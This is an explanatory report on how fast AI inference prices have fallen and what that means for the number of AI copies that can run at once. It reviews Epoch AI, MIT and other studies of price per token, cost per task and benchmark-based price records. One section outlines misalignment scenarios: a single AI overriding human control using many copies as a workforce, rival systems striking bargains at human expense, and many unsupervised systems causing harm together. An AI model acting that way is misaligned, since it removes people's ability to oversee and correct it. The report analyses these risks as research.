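# Falling AI inference prices and the number of AI copies in use

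## What an AI model's price measures and what counts as a copy

An AI language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue whatever text someone gives it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their developers charge by the amount of text that goes in and comes out, and since 2021 the price of a given level of performance has fallen roughly tenfold a year, by common estimates. The same money now pays for far more work, which more copies of a model can do at once for more people and firms. That growth matters to the study of AI risk, where writers disagree about whether the danger lies mainly in one powerful system or in a great many systems that nobody oversees as a whole. Estimating the number of copies from prices takes some care, because a price list doesn't show what a model can do or how much text it needs to do it.

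### Tokens and inference

A token is the unit of text in which a language model reads and writes. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that one token is about four characters, or three quarters of an English word. Common words usually take one token and rare words several. For example, "trumpet" is one token and "flugelhorn" is four in John D. Cook's *The difference between tokens and words* (2025). Images and other files are also counted in tokens, as Google's *Understand and count tokens* explains. Models split the same text differently, so a million tokens from one company is only roughly equivalent to a million from another.

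Inference means running a trained model to produce output. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes this process for Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The chips first process all the input tokens in parallel and store the intermediate results in memory. Then they write the answer one token at a time, and for each token they fetch the whole model from memory, about 500 gigabytes, along with the stored results for that conversation. The speed of arithmetic limits the first stage, and the speed of fetching data from memory limits the second.

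Fetching 500 gigabytes to produce a fragment of a word would be very expensive for a single user, so providers let one fetch serve many conversations. On a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips, in Epoch AI's idealised calculation, the fetches for 1,000 output tokens take 0.87 seconds however many users share them, and each user adds about half a millisecond. The rack would write roughly 1,000 tokens a second with one user and more than 600,000 with 870 users. Beyond that point arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and adding users doesn't increase output. Real hardware is slower, and after adding a further speed-up technique and calibrating against measured runs, Epoch AI estimated the rack's output at about 400,000 tokens a second. The cost of a token therefore depends heavily on how fully a provider can use its machines.

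Providers set separate prices per million tokens of input and output. Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input on its Opus models, and OpenAI charges six times as much on Sol and Luna, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026). The gap in underlying costs may be wider. *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* estimates that, for the largest models, an output token costs 6 to 15 times as much to produce as an input token. Input still makes up much of the bill because there is so much more of it. A typical request from a coding agent, a model that works through a programming job in many steps, has about 25,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. At a five-to-one price ratio, input accounts for five sixths of the charge, before any discount for input that the provider has already processed and stored.

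### What a provider charges and what it pays

A company can set a price well above or below the cost of serving the customer. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho estimated in *Can AI companies become profitable?* (2026) that OpenAI took in about $6 billion between August and December 2025, while GPT-5 was its main model, and spent about $4 billion on computing for inference. That leaves a gross margin (the share of revenue that remains after direct costs) of about 30%. Free users accounted for 40 to 50% of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025, so the margin on paying customers was higher.

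Anthropic's revenue has changed quickly relative to its spending on compute. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports from the company's prospectus that revenue was 2.08 times compute spending in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 0.7 times two quarters earlier. The ratio fell to 1.72 in the third quarter, according to Sacra, an investment-research firm. Sacra cautions that the compute figure covers more than serving customers, so the ratio can't be used to calculate gross margin.

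List prices also change for reasons that have little to do with engineering. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%, and one analyst told the magazine that falling prices reflected both forced cuts and customers trading down to simpler models. Trading down lowers the average price paid even if no model gets cheaper. Subscribers can also pay far less than list price. By a calculation in DSHR's Blog (2026), a $200 monthly plan could buy tokens worth $8,000 at list price from Anthropic, or $14,000 from OpenAI. PitchBook thinks the lowest prices on the market are below the cost of serving.

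Shrinking margins can explain only part of a long decline, though. A provider with a 70% margin can cut its price by a factor of 3.3 by giving up the whole margin, but only once. Several tenfold falls in a row require either lower costs or ever larger subsidies. The source of a price cut also matters for counting copies, because a cut that comes out of the provider's margin lets customers afford more tokens but doesn't let the existing chips produce more.

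### Benchmarks and fixed capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Well-known ones include AIME (problems from an American mathematics competition), GPQA (hard science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming).

Companies replace their models every few months, so "the price of AI" means little until someone specifies which AI. The usual solution is to hold capability fixed by tracking the lowest price of any model that reaches a chosen score on a chosen benchmark. The model that sets the price changes over time. *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?*, from the venture capital firm Wing VC, describes its price series in these terms. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, GPT-5 scored close to 152 in August 2025. By May 2026, Kimi K2.6 had reached 152 at $4 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's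 newer GPT-5.5 scored 8 points more and cost 7.5 times as much. A price series for GPT-5's level of capability would therefore include Kimi K2.6, even though a different company made it, and leave out GPT-5.5.

The method's weakest point is its assumption that two models with the same score are worth the same to a user. Philipp Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* notes that Qwen 3.5-35B, a small model from Alibaba, matches Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on select benchmarks at $0.10 per million input tokens against $3.00. A buyer whose work resembles some other benchmark may find no match. Even the best scores are an uncertain guide to whether a model can do a whole job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a test from November 2026 in which the group gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index. The price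 of getting a job done may therefore have fallen by more or less than the price of reaching a given benchmark score.

### Price per token and cost per task

Suppose model A costs $10 per million tokens and uses 10,000 tokens to finish a task, while model B costs $2 per million and uses 100,000. The task costs $0.10 with A and $0.20 with B, even though B's price per token is one-fifth of A's.

When input and output have separate rates, the cost of a task is the input price times the number of input tokens, plus the output price times the number of output tokens. The number of output tokens is hard to predict because reasoning models, now the common kind, write long intermediate working before they answer. Providers bill these thinking tokens as output, even if the user never sees them.

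In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model with a lower list price costs more to use. They ran eight models on nine benchmarks and compared every pair of models on each benchmark, making 252 comparisons. In 55 of them, or 21.8%, the model with the lower list price cost more. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 78% below that of GPT-5.2, yet the full set of tasks cost $643 with Gemini and $527 with GPT-5.2. On one competition problem about a lottery, both models answered correctly, but GPT-5.2 used 461 thinking tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749, which made Gemini's answer about two and a half times as expensive. Leaving thinking tokens out of the bills eliminated 70% of the reversals.

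Chen and colleagues define a model's "listed price" as its input rate plus its output rate. Many buyers use this measure, but it is crude, and a different weighting would change the order of some pairs of models. The main finding does not depend on the weighting, because the gap in thinking tokens is so large. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* similarly found that models with published parameters used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, which sometimes cancelled out their lower prices. The cost of a task can also vary for a single model. When Chen and colleagues repeated identical queries, the number of thinking tokens varied by a factor of up to 9.7.

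*ReGE* (2026), a paper on a method for guiding AI agents with lessons from earlier runs, compared several OpenAI models on the same 468 tasks. It reports a cost of $0.009 per task for GPT-6 Luna and about $0.36 for the older GPT-5.6 Terra, so cost per task can also drop sharply from one generation to the next. Those figures count every attempt, whether or not it succeeded. If a user can tell good answers from bad and retries until one is good, the average cost of a solved task is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. For example, a model that costs $0.05 per attempt and succeeds one time in five costs $0.25 per solved task. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) warns that its label "lower-priced" refers to token rates, not to the cost of a solved task. A low token price does not help with tasks a model cannot do, and two of the models in that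 study solved none of 30 command-line tasks in their plain single-answer mode.

### Copies, the AI population and deployers

A company trains a model once and can then run it as often as its chips allow. Training a leading model commonly takes tens of thousands of chips, while running one instance takes a few dozen, according to an Epoch AI essay. An instance is the model as loaded into memory, and it can serve hundreds of conversations at once. This report counts each stream of tokens the model is working on as a separate copy. The copies on a rack share a single set of parameters, but each uses a slice of the chips' time and some memory of its own. For Kimi K2.6, each copy's own memory is about 280 megabytes when the conversation is 8,000 tokens long, and it grows in proportion to the length. Long conversations also use up the chips' computing capacity faster. At 25,000 tokens, the rack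 reaches its limit at about 130 users, down from 870. A copy halfway through a long programming job therefore takes up far more of a machine than one answering a short question.

Doubling inference compute doubles the number of copies and, if there is enough work for them, doubles output. More training compute also raises output, because a better-trained model needs less inference for the same result. The Epoch AI essay models output as proportional to I × T^c, where I is inference compute, T is training compute and c is a constant of about 1, though its value is very uncertain. If c is exactly 1, doubling both I and T quadruples output. The relation typically holds only over a few factors of ten.

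Token prices give a rough idea of what it costs to keep a copy running. A copy that writes 35 tokens a second, about the slowest speed that users find acceptable, produces about three million tokens a day. Excluding input, that costs about $12 a day at Kimi K2.6's output price and about $90 at GPT-5.5's. Each tenfold fall in price lets the same budget support ten times as many copies, if there are enough chips to run them.

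The number of copies means little without the speed of each one. *Counting AGIs*, which collects several such estimates, quotes a calculation that the developer of GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it in parallel, each at ten words a second. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, has a leading company running about a million copies at the end of 2027, each at 500 words a second, or 50 times the speed of human thought. Together, those copies would produce as many words per second as 50 million copies thinking at human speed. If each step in a long chain depends on the one before, a fast copy can also finish the chain sooner than any number of slow ones.

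The AI population is all the copies running at one time, whoever runs them. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that chips shipped through 2027 could run anywhere from 33 million agents on frontier models, the most capable ones available, to billions on efficient open models. A deployer is any person or organisation that runs a model or builds a product on it. A hospital that buys tokens from Anthropic for an appointment assistant is a deployer, and so is a student running Qwen 3.5-35B at home. The student can do this because Qwen is an open-weight model, meaning its developer has published the trained parameters, and because it fits on a single consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Anthropic can monitor the hospital's account and close it, but Alibaba, which developed Qwen, cannot monitor or cut off the student's use.

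### Three forms of misalignment scenario

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its makers and users did not intend. Writers usually describe a catastrophe from misalignment in one of three ways. In a single-system scenario, one misaligned AI gains enough power to override human control. It may run as a great many copies, but they share the same aims and so act as one party. In a second scenario, a few rival systems, each run by a different company or state, compete or strike bargains at human expense. In a population-level scenario, many AI systems cause harm by acting together or side by side, with no single system responsible.

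The number of copies matters for a different reason in each case. A single misaligned system can use its copies as a workforce, and their number determines whether it can do the work of a small office or a large country. Copies of other models also matter, since people can set them to watch for trouble. Among a few rivals, each one's share of the total matters most, and a fall in price that reaches all of them equally may leave the balance unchanged. In a large population, the total number of copies matters. Ten times as many copies have about a hundred times as many possible pairings, and a fault that affects one copy in a million on a given day will affect about ten a day among ten million. The number of deployers matters separately, because each chooses the instructions and safeguards for its own copies, and some will choose no safeguards.

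## Price records: the cheapest model that reaches a given score

To get a yearly rate of decline from the lowest price at a fixed score, an analyst first lists every model that reaches the score, with its price and the date of that price. Going through the list in date order, the analyst keeps a model only if it costs less than every earlier model on the list. That leaves a falling staircase of record prices, and the analyst fits an exponential curve to it. In practice this means fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the price:

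ln(price) = a − b × t

Here t is time in years, a sets the starting level and b the steepness. The price falls by a factor of e^b each year, so b = 2.3 means a tenfold annual fall.

### Early estimates from token prices

Appenzeller (2024), in *Welcome to LLMflation*, made an early estimate of this kind for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When OpenAI's GPT-3 became publicly available in November 2021, it was the only model that could score 42 on the test, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later the cheapest model with that score was Meta's small open-weight model Llama 3.2 3B, which the hosting company Together.ai sold for $0.06. The price had fallen a thousandfold, or tenfold a year. For a score of 83, which became available with GPT-4 in March 2023, Appenzeller found a 62-fold fall in about 20 months,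 or roughly 12-fold a year.

He calculated that, at the new price, a model of GPT-3's class could process a year of one person's speech, at ten hours a day, for about $2. He searched only OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and the Llama family, so he may have missed some cheaper ones.

Adamczewski (2025), in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, applied the method more widely for Epoch AI. He used six benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions), two sets of mathematics problems, HumanEval (coding) and Chatbot Arena, where people pick the better of two chatbots' answers. Each time a model beat all earlier ones on a benchmark, its score became a new threshold, and he tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached it from then on. He averaged input and output prices, giving input three times the weight, so a model that charges $30 for input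 and $60 for output counts as $37.50.

Epoch AI's data for GPT-4's MMLU score of 86 contain five record prices, in dollars per million tokens. The last column is the price on the fitted curve on the same date.

| Model | Date | MMLU score | Price | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 86 | $37.50 | $66.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 87 | $15.00 | $11.00 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 87 | $7.50 | $2.63 |
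| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 86 | $2.19 | $2.44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | 88 | $0.18 | $0.35 |

Six other models in the data scored 86 or more, but none was cheaper than the record price at the time of its release. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, came out in June 2024 with a score of 88 and a price of $6.00, a month after Gemini 1.5 Pro had reached 86 for $2.19.

From the first row to the last, the price fell by a factor of 208 in 1.9 years, or about 17 times a year (208^(1/1.9)). The fitted curve gives a similar rate, about 16 times a year, but it matches the individual prices only loosely. GPT-4o cost nearly three times what the curve gives for its date, and the largest single drop, about twelvefold, came at the end, after more than eight months without a new record.

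The two calculations sometimes differ more. On GPQA Diamond, the price of matching GPT-4's score of 33% fell from $37.50 to $0.12 in 21 months. Calculated from the first and last prices, that is a 27-fold drop per year. The fitted curve gives 40-fold per year, the figure Epoch AI published.

The choice of threshold matters even more. If the MMLU threshold is 87 instead of 86, the series starts eight months later with GPT-4 Turbo at $15.00, no longer includes Gemini 1.5 Pro and still ends with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The fitted curve then falls by a factor of about 36 per year, more than twice as fast as with a threshold of 86. Benchmark scores aren't precise to one point. Epoch AI compared 33 of its GPQA Diamond results with those of another testing group, Artificial Analysis, and the scores differed by 2.9 points on average.

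Adamczewski found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50, across all six benchmarks and every score threshold with at least four record prices. The slowest declines were for GPT-3.5-level scores on MMLU and HumanEval, measured over about a year and a half. The fastest was for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, where the price fell 63-fold in seven months, from $7.50 in May 2024 to $0.12 in December. The factor of 900 extrapolates that decline to a full year. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which uses regressions, estimates that prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

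The fastest price declines all began after January 2024, which could mean either that prices had started falling faster or that short, recent data series produce steep estimates. When Adamczewski dropped all data from before 2024 to test this, the median rate of decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year. It rose even for scores that models had first reached before 2024, which suggests that the decline really did accelerate then. He wrote that it was unclear whether the fastest rates would last.

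### Epoch AI's measurement of September 2026

Adamczewski left out reasoning models because they write so many more tokens than other models that their price per token is misleading. He also found that the cost of running a whole benchmark had mostly fallen about as fast as token prices. In the case with the largest gap, of the six he checked, the benchmark cost fell by a factor of 200 a year and the token price by a factor of 400. But reasoning models are now the usual kind. In an expanded version of their comparison, covering 12 kinds of task, Chen and colleagues found that the model with the lower list price cost more to run in 32% of pairings.

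*The plunging price of thought*, a 2026 Epoch AI report by Roodman and Emberson, therefore measures cost per question, the average cost of a model's answer to a benchmark question, including thinking tokens. For five benchmarks covering mathematics, hard sciences and games of skill such as chess, it tracks the cheapest way of reaching a given score at different dates since 2023. Roodman and Bye (2026) summarise the results in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*.

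The cost fell by an average of 47% a quarter, so something that cost a dollar at the start of the year cost about 8 cents at the end. This is the headline 13-fold annual fall. The cost of solving game-like puzzles fell more slowly, by 39 to 43% a quarter, or 7- to 10-fold a year. The cost of solving mathematics problems fell by 50 to 52% a quarter, or 16- to 19-fold a year. Roodman and Bye see coarser evidence that costs have fallen at the average rate since November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3, but the detailed data start in 2023.

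The main example is GPQA Diamond, on which OpenAI's o3 scored 75% for about $0.30 a question. GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI released in mid-2026, reached the same score for about $0.0004 a question. The price fell 725-fold, based on unrounded figures. At these prices, $1,000 buys about 3,300 answers from o3 or 2.5 million from Luna.

How fast the price fell depends on the date used for o3. Roodman and Bye give 31 January 2025, just under 18 months before Luna, which means the price fell by a factor of about 80 per year. Epoch AI's own table of model releases gives 16 April 2025, about 15 months before Luna, which raises the factor to nearly 200 per year. Both figures are far above 13, so this example is a poor guide to the average.

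The steep price fall in the example probably has to do with how recently a model had first reached that score. When a model first reaches a given score, its price is falling by 66% a quarter, or a factor of 75 a year. Two years later, it is falling by 32% a quarter, or a factor of 4.7 a year. If the decline slows steadily, the price falls by a factor of about 350 over those two years, mostly in the first. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, before competition and better technology bring the price down. To the extent that they are right, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins and doesn't increase the number of copies the chips can run.

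The 13-fold average therefore also depends on its mix of old and new scores. Tracking only scores from the past year shows a much steeper fall than tracking GPT-3's level from 2021. This may be one reason the median in the 2025 study, which had many short series, was so much higher, at 50.

The cost of reaching a given score doesn't always fall smoothly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, costs changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026). The cost of reaching a particular score next year is therefore much less certain than the average suggests.

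### The comparison with other technologies

Roodman and Bye compare the fall with the price histories of other technologies. AI has been getting cheaper four times as fast as DNA sequencing, six times as fast as computing, 18 times as fast as lithium batteries and 54 times as fast as electricity. These multiples compare exponential rates. For example, lithium batteries became about 100 times cheaper in the 33 years between 1991 and 2024. At a 13-fold fall per year, AI becomes 100 times cheaper in about 22 months, roughly one-eighteenth of the time.

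These series cover different periods. The electricity series ends in 1973 and the computing series in 2001, as TechSpot notes, while detailed prices for AI cover only three years. A technology's first few years may also be unusual. If the price for every score had already slowed to its later rate of decline, 4.7 times a year, AI prices would still be falling faster than any of the four, but by a much smaller margin.

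Another difference is that two models with the same score on a science test may differ a good deal in everything else, whereas a kilowatt-hour of electricity was the same product in 1900 and 1970. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market and for the comparison with other technologies. They think their numbers are reasonably representative of reality but caution against taking them as exact.

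Nils Lehr, commenting under Roodman and Bye's summary, also objected that part of the price fall is a subsidy, because investors have covered larger losses at AI companies than they ever did for the older technologies. He expected the curve to be much flatter with the losses added in. Adding them would raise the price level, but it would flatten the curve only if the subsidy per answer had kept growing relative to the price. Adamczewski found no clear evidence that shrinking profit margins explained some of the earlier price drops.

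### Coding tasks as a check

Most of these series are based on exam-like questions with short answers. Coding benchmarks are closer to paid work, and two of them include cost records.

WeirdML consists of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model writes code, sees how the code performs and tries again, over five rounds. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 cost about $0.60 per task. By the summer of 2025, Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, matched its score for about $0.0014, roughly 430 times less. A curve fitted across all score levels from 5% to 55% shows the cost halving about every two months, which is a 64-fold drop per year.

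That rate depends on the fitting method. A regression can treat the scatter around the line as error in the costs, in the dates or in both, and the three choices give halving times between 1.7 and 2.4 months, which means costs fall by a factor of about 33 to 146 a year. Even the low end seems too steep compared with the raw costs. The cost of reaching a given accuracy on WeirdML often fell more than a hundredfold over two years, which can be as little as tenfold a year. Halving every two months would make it 4,096 times cheaper over the same period. The age of the scores probably explains the gap here too, because the curve pools old score levels with ones that models had only just reached.

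The second benchmark, Aider Polyglot, has 225 programming exercises in six languages. Its cost records went back only about a year at the time, and the same three regressions give halving times of 1.0, 1.4 and 2.4 months. These are equivalent to costs falling by a factor of between 31 and more than 3,000 per year, so the Aider data are enough to confirm that the cost of coding fell quickly but not to estimate the rate precisely.

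*What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, published in August 2026 by the scientific software consultancy CatalystNeuro, provides a broader check. It uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, in which multi-step agent tasks make up 34% of the score and coding 24%. A score that cost $1.22 per task to reach in February cost $0.022 in August, a 56-fold fall in under six months. The consultancy wanted a model to read about ten thousand scientific papers and find which had reused certain datasets. In August, the job cost a little over $100 with a model that matched the best of that spring. At March prices it would have cost several thousand dollars, and the firm would have had the model read only a sample of the papers.

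*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, reports that the cost of running the same index falls by a factor of about 73 a year. MIRI is interested in how this affects training, because developers train new models on written reasoning from existing ones, and that reasoning also gets cheaper to produce.

The coding and agent figures are all well above 13 times a year, but they cover short periods and recent scores, where Roodman and Bye also found the steepest falls. Given these figures, prices are unlikely to have fallen only for exam questions.

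### Contaminated scores

The method does not correct for inflated benchmark scores, which favours cheap models. Developers may accidentally train a model on a benchmark's questions, or use what they know about the benchmark to guide training. Adamczewski thinks the second practice has become more common since 2024. Either can lift a small model over a threshold it would otherwise miss. The record is the lowest price among all the models that pass, so a single model with an inflated score can set it. The chance of finding such a model grows with the number of models on sale, so the record price could fall somewhat even if no model got better.

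Microsoft's Phi 4, a small open-weight model from December 2024, shows how large the effect might be. In Epoch AI's data, it matches GPT-4o's 53% on GPQA Diamond and scores 65% to GPT-4o's 48% on the harder set of mathematics problems. It cost $0.12 per million tokens, compared with $7.50 for GPT-4o. But on Chatbot Arena, where people judge the answers, Phi 4 was rated below GPT-4 Turbo, a model older than GPT-4o. The fitted price curve falls by a factor of about 180 per year for GPT-4o's Arena rating and nearly 900 for its GPQA Diamond score.

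This doesn't prove contamination. A small model can be good at science and mathematics but dull in conversation, and Arena voters may reward style as well as substance. Still, the replacement would have disappointed a buyer who needed GPT-4o for general work.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tried to measure the effect of benchmark contamination. He built a quality-adjusted price index from many benchmarks, then rebuilt it without those flagged for contamination. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998. The full index had fallen by 0.73 log points a year, and removing the flagged benchmarks shifted that rate by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6. The measured price trend can therefore be far off even when the ranking is stable. Zhu's index differs from the cheapest-model method, so the error may not be the same size there.

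### The cheapest model and the typical one

Even with perfect benchmarks, a record price would apply only to buyers who always switch to the cheapest model that is good enough. Most buyers instead stay with a supplier they know or move to a newer, better model when one comes out.

Fortune reported data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, on what American businesses pay for AI. The average price fell 41% in about six months, from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to $0.68 in September. At 47% a quarter, it would have fallen 72%. If the decline in Ramp's data continued for a year, prices would fall by a factor of about 3, compared with 13 at the 47% quarterly rate. Frontier models still accounted for 45% of usage in September, down from about 53% in early August.

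Ramp's average also falls when customers switch to simpler models, while Epoch AI's 13-fold figure is for a fixed score and doesn't depend on what customers buy. The fixed-score figure is close to an upper limit on growth in the number of copies. A company with a constant budget could run 13 times as many copies after a year if it accepted last year's performance and found the cheapest supplier. A company that upgrades to each new frontier model gets more capable copies, but perhaps not a larger number of them.

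In Epoch AI's 2025 data, the last record price in 11 of the 21 series belonged to one of Google's Gemini models, which customers can only use through Google's services or its partners. In the other ten it belonged to an open-weight model, Phi 4 in nine and a small Llama in one. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, using the example of o3 and Luna, that open models are less of a threat to the leading companies than they appear, because the companies' own models keep getting cheaper at any given level. If he is right, a larger share of the cheap copies will run where a developer can monitor them and shut them off. In early 2025, though, the cheapest way to get GPT-4o's score in science or mathematics was a model that anyone could download.

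## Statistical studies: how the measured rate depends on the method

The record-price method leaves out most of the available prices. Epoch AI's series for GPT-4's MMLU score contains only five. A regression can use many more models, including some that never set a record, and gives a margin of error, but it requires an assumption about how price rises with capability. Statistical studies have found annual price falls of anywhere from 7% to 96%, depending mainly on what they treat as the same product and whose prices they use.

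### One equation for many models

*The Price of Progress* (Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch, Matthias Mertens and Neil Thompson of MIT, November 2025, revised March 2026) estimates how the cost of running an entire benchmark has changed. The researchers took the cheapest provider's token prices for each model from archived copies of the Artificial Analysis website and multiplied them by the number of tokens, including thinking tokens, that the model had used in Epoch AI's benchmark runs.

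The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. Each change in a model's price added a data point, so GPQA Diamond has 138 points for 93 models. SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real software bugs, has only 21 points for 19 models. The third benchmark is a set of practice problems for the AIME competition.

For their main estimate, the researchers dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, because a buyer who cares about cost would have no reason to choose it. They fitted this equation to the rest:

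ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

Here the price is the cost of running the benchmark once, and t is time in years. The logit of a score s between 0 and 1 is ln(s / (1 − s)). It spreads out scores near the top, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts for as much as one from 50% to 68%. β₁ measures how much more a higher score costs, and β₂ is the yearly change in the price of a given score. A β₂ of −1.67 means the price falls 5.3-fold each year.

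The estimated annual factors depend on which models stay in the sample:

| Benchmark | Unbeaten models | 90% interval | All models | Unbeaten open-weight models | All open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| AIME practice problems | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6 | no estimate | no estimate |

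The researchers summarise the first column of results as a 5- to 10-fold fall per year. The programming estimate is weak evidence, because its interval runs from a price rise to a 32-fold fall. The WeirdML and Aider records are better evidence that coding got cheaper.

Dropping the beaten models raises every estimate of how fast prices fall, because a later model then stays in the sample only if it is cheaper or better than the earlier ones. Dropping them may be right for a buyer who only wants the benchmark score. But developers also build models for speed and for abilities that a given benchmark doesn't test, so a beaten model can still be a sensible purchase.

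The equation also assumes that prices fall at the same rate at every score, but in the data they do not. When the researchers sorted models into bands by GPQA Diamond score and followed the cheapest models in each, the price fell 31-fold a year in the top band and 1.7-fold in the bottom band. Roodman and Bye also found that prices fell fastest for scores that models had only just reached. A single pooled rate is therefore an average over new and old capabilities. In the band from 40% to 60%, the price dropped so suddenly that a straight line fits badly. The researchers suspect that competition caused the drop.

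They give three reasons why their estimates are lower than the 9- to 900-fold yearly price falls that Epoch AI reported in 2025. They count the tokens each model uses, they start in 2024 and so miss the market's first months, and they have nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. The first reason can't explain the gap between their estimates and the 13-fold fall that Roodman found in 2026, because that figure also includes thinking tokens. Roodman looks for the cheapest way to reach a score across reasoning settings and token budgets as well as models. A strong new model on a low setting can be the cheapest option, which may account for some of the difference. The 13-fold figure is within their interval for the AIME problems and slightly above their interval for GPQA Diamond.

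### Algorithms, hardware and competition

A price can fall because models need less computation, because chips get cheaper or because sellers accept lower margins. Only the first lets the chips already in data centres run more copies of a model with a given capability. *The Price of Progress* tries to separate the three.

The method relies on open-weight models. Anyone with the hardware can host one, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it, and a fall in that price should reflect better technology. The price of a given score from open-weight models fell about 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on the AIME problems. The researchers assume that the cost of hardware with a given performance falls by 30% a year, which makes inference about 1.4 times cheaper. Dividing by that leaves a factor of about 3.2 or 3.3, which they attribute to algorithms. They attribute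 the difference between closed and open-weight models to competition. If the rates for all models stand in for the closed ones, the split works out like this:

- GPQA Diamond: 5.3 = 3.2 (algorithms) × 1.4 (hardware) × 1.2 (competition)
- AIME practice problems: 11.7 = 3.3 (algorithms) × 1.4 (hardware) × 2.5 (competition)

Algorithms are the largest factor on both benchmarks. Competition contributes little on the first but almost as much as algorithms on the second, so the size of its contribution is very uncertain. If the threefold figure is right, a fixed stock of chips could run about three times as many copies each year at the previous year's level of performance, far fewer than a 13-fold fall in price would suggest.

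"Algorithms" here means whatever is left after subtracting the other two, so it includes better training data, distillation and new model designs, as well as any error in the other two estimates. The 90% interval for the open-weight figure on GPQA Diamond is 1.5 to 6.8. The result also depends on dropping the beaten models. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year. That is less than the assumed hardware gain, so algorithms would have made no contribution.

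The assumption that open-weight prices track costs is plausible for some models and doubtful for others. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests on to many AI providers. Fourteen open-weight models had at least ten competing hosts in late 2025, but 137 had only one. The number of hosting companies that had ever appeared on the marketplace rose from 27 to 90 in about a year. New entrants probably reduced profit margins on open-weight models too, in which case some of the threefold gain came from competition.

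Gundlach, Lynch and their two colleagues had faced this objection before. An earlier online analysis of theirs used the lowest price of each open-weight model as a proxy for its cost, and a commenter questioned whether price and cost are close enough. They agreed that many hosts set prices for a fast service, which costs more than a slow one, and hoped that choosing the cheapest host would reduce the problem. They knew of no data that could test the assumption directly.

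That analysis also shows how much the choice of method can change the result. It used a single set of prices, collected in mid-2025, for models of different ages. All the hosts were running current hardware, so the prices didn't need adjusting for chips. When the researchers grouped open-weight models into three bands by their score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and followed the cheapest model in each, prices fell by an average of 11.8-fold a year. A regression on all the models, controlling for score, gave a fall of 3- to 4-fold a year. Input prices also fell almost twice as fast as output prices, so work that is mostly reading got cheaper faster than work that is mostly writing.

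*The Price of Progress* compares its threefold annual gain with an experiment on energy use, which found a 3.1-fold improvement from sources other than hardware. But that improvement took place between 2023 and 2025, so it is closer to 1.8-fold a year, which favours the lower estimates.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) attributes even less of the fall in costs to hardware. It assigns chips a contribution of −0.9% and essentially everything else to software and model design. Its software share is also a residual, and contributions outside 0 to 100% suggest that the breakdown is rough. Both studies find that cheaper chips explain little of the fall between 2024 and 2026, though they disagree about whether chips contributed at all.

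### The price of the best model

The price of reaching a fixed score fell during these years, but the cost of running the best model rose. *The Price of Progress* found that this cost grew by a factor of 3 to 18 a year on all three of its benchmarks. Both can happen because a small gain in the top score can take far more computation. In the paper's example, the price of inference falls 10-fold but a score one point higher takes 100 times as much inference, so running the best model costs 10 times as much as before.

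They also estimated how much of the progress in scores depended on this extra spending. For the unbeaten models on GPQA Diamond, the logit of the score rose by 1.30 a year. With the cost of running the benchmark held constant, it rose by 0.68 a year, so about half of the progress was associated with more expensive inference. Holding cost constant reduced the yearly rise less on the AIME problems (from 2.6 to 2.2) and on SWE-bench Verified (from 1.1 to 0.9). The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct answers, helped most with mathematics and programming and doesn't directly make a model more expensive to run.

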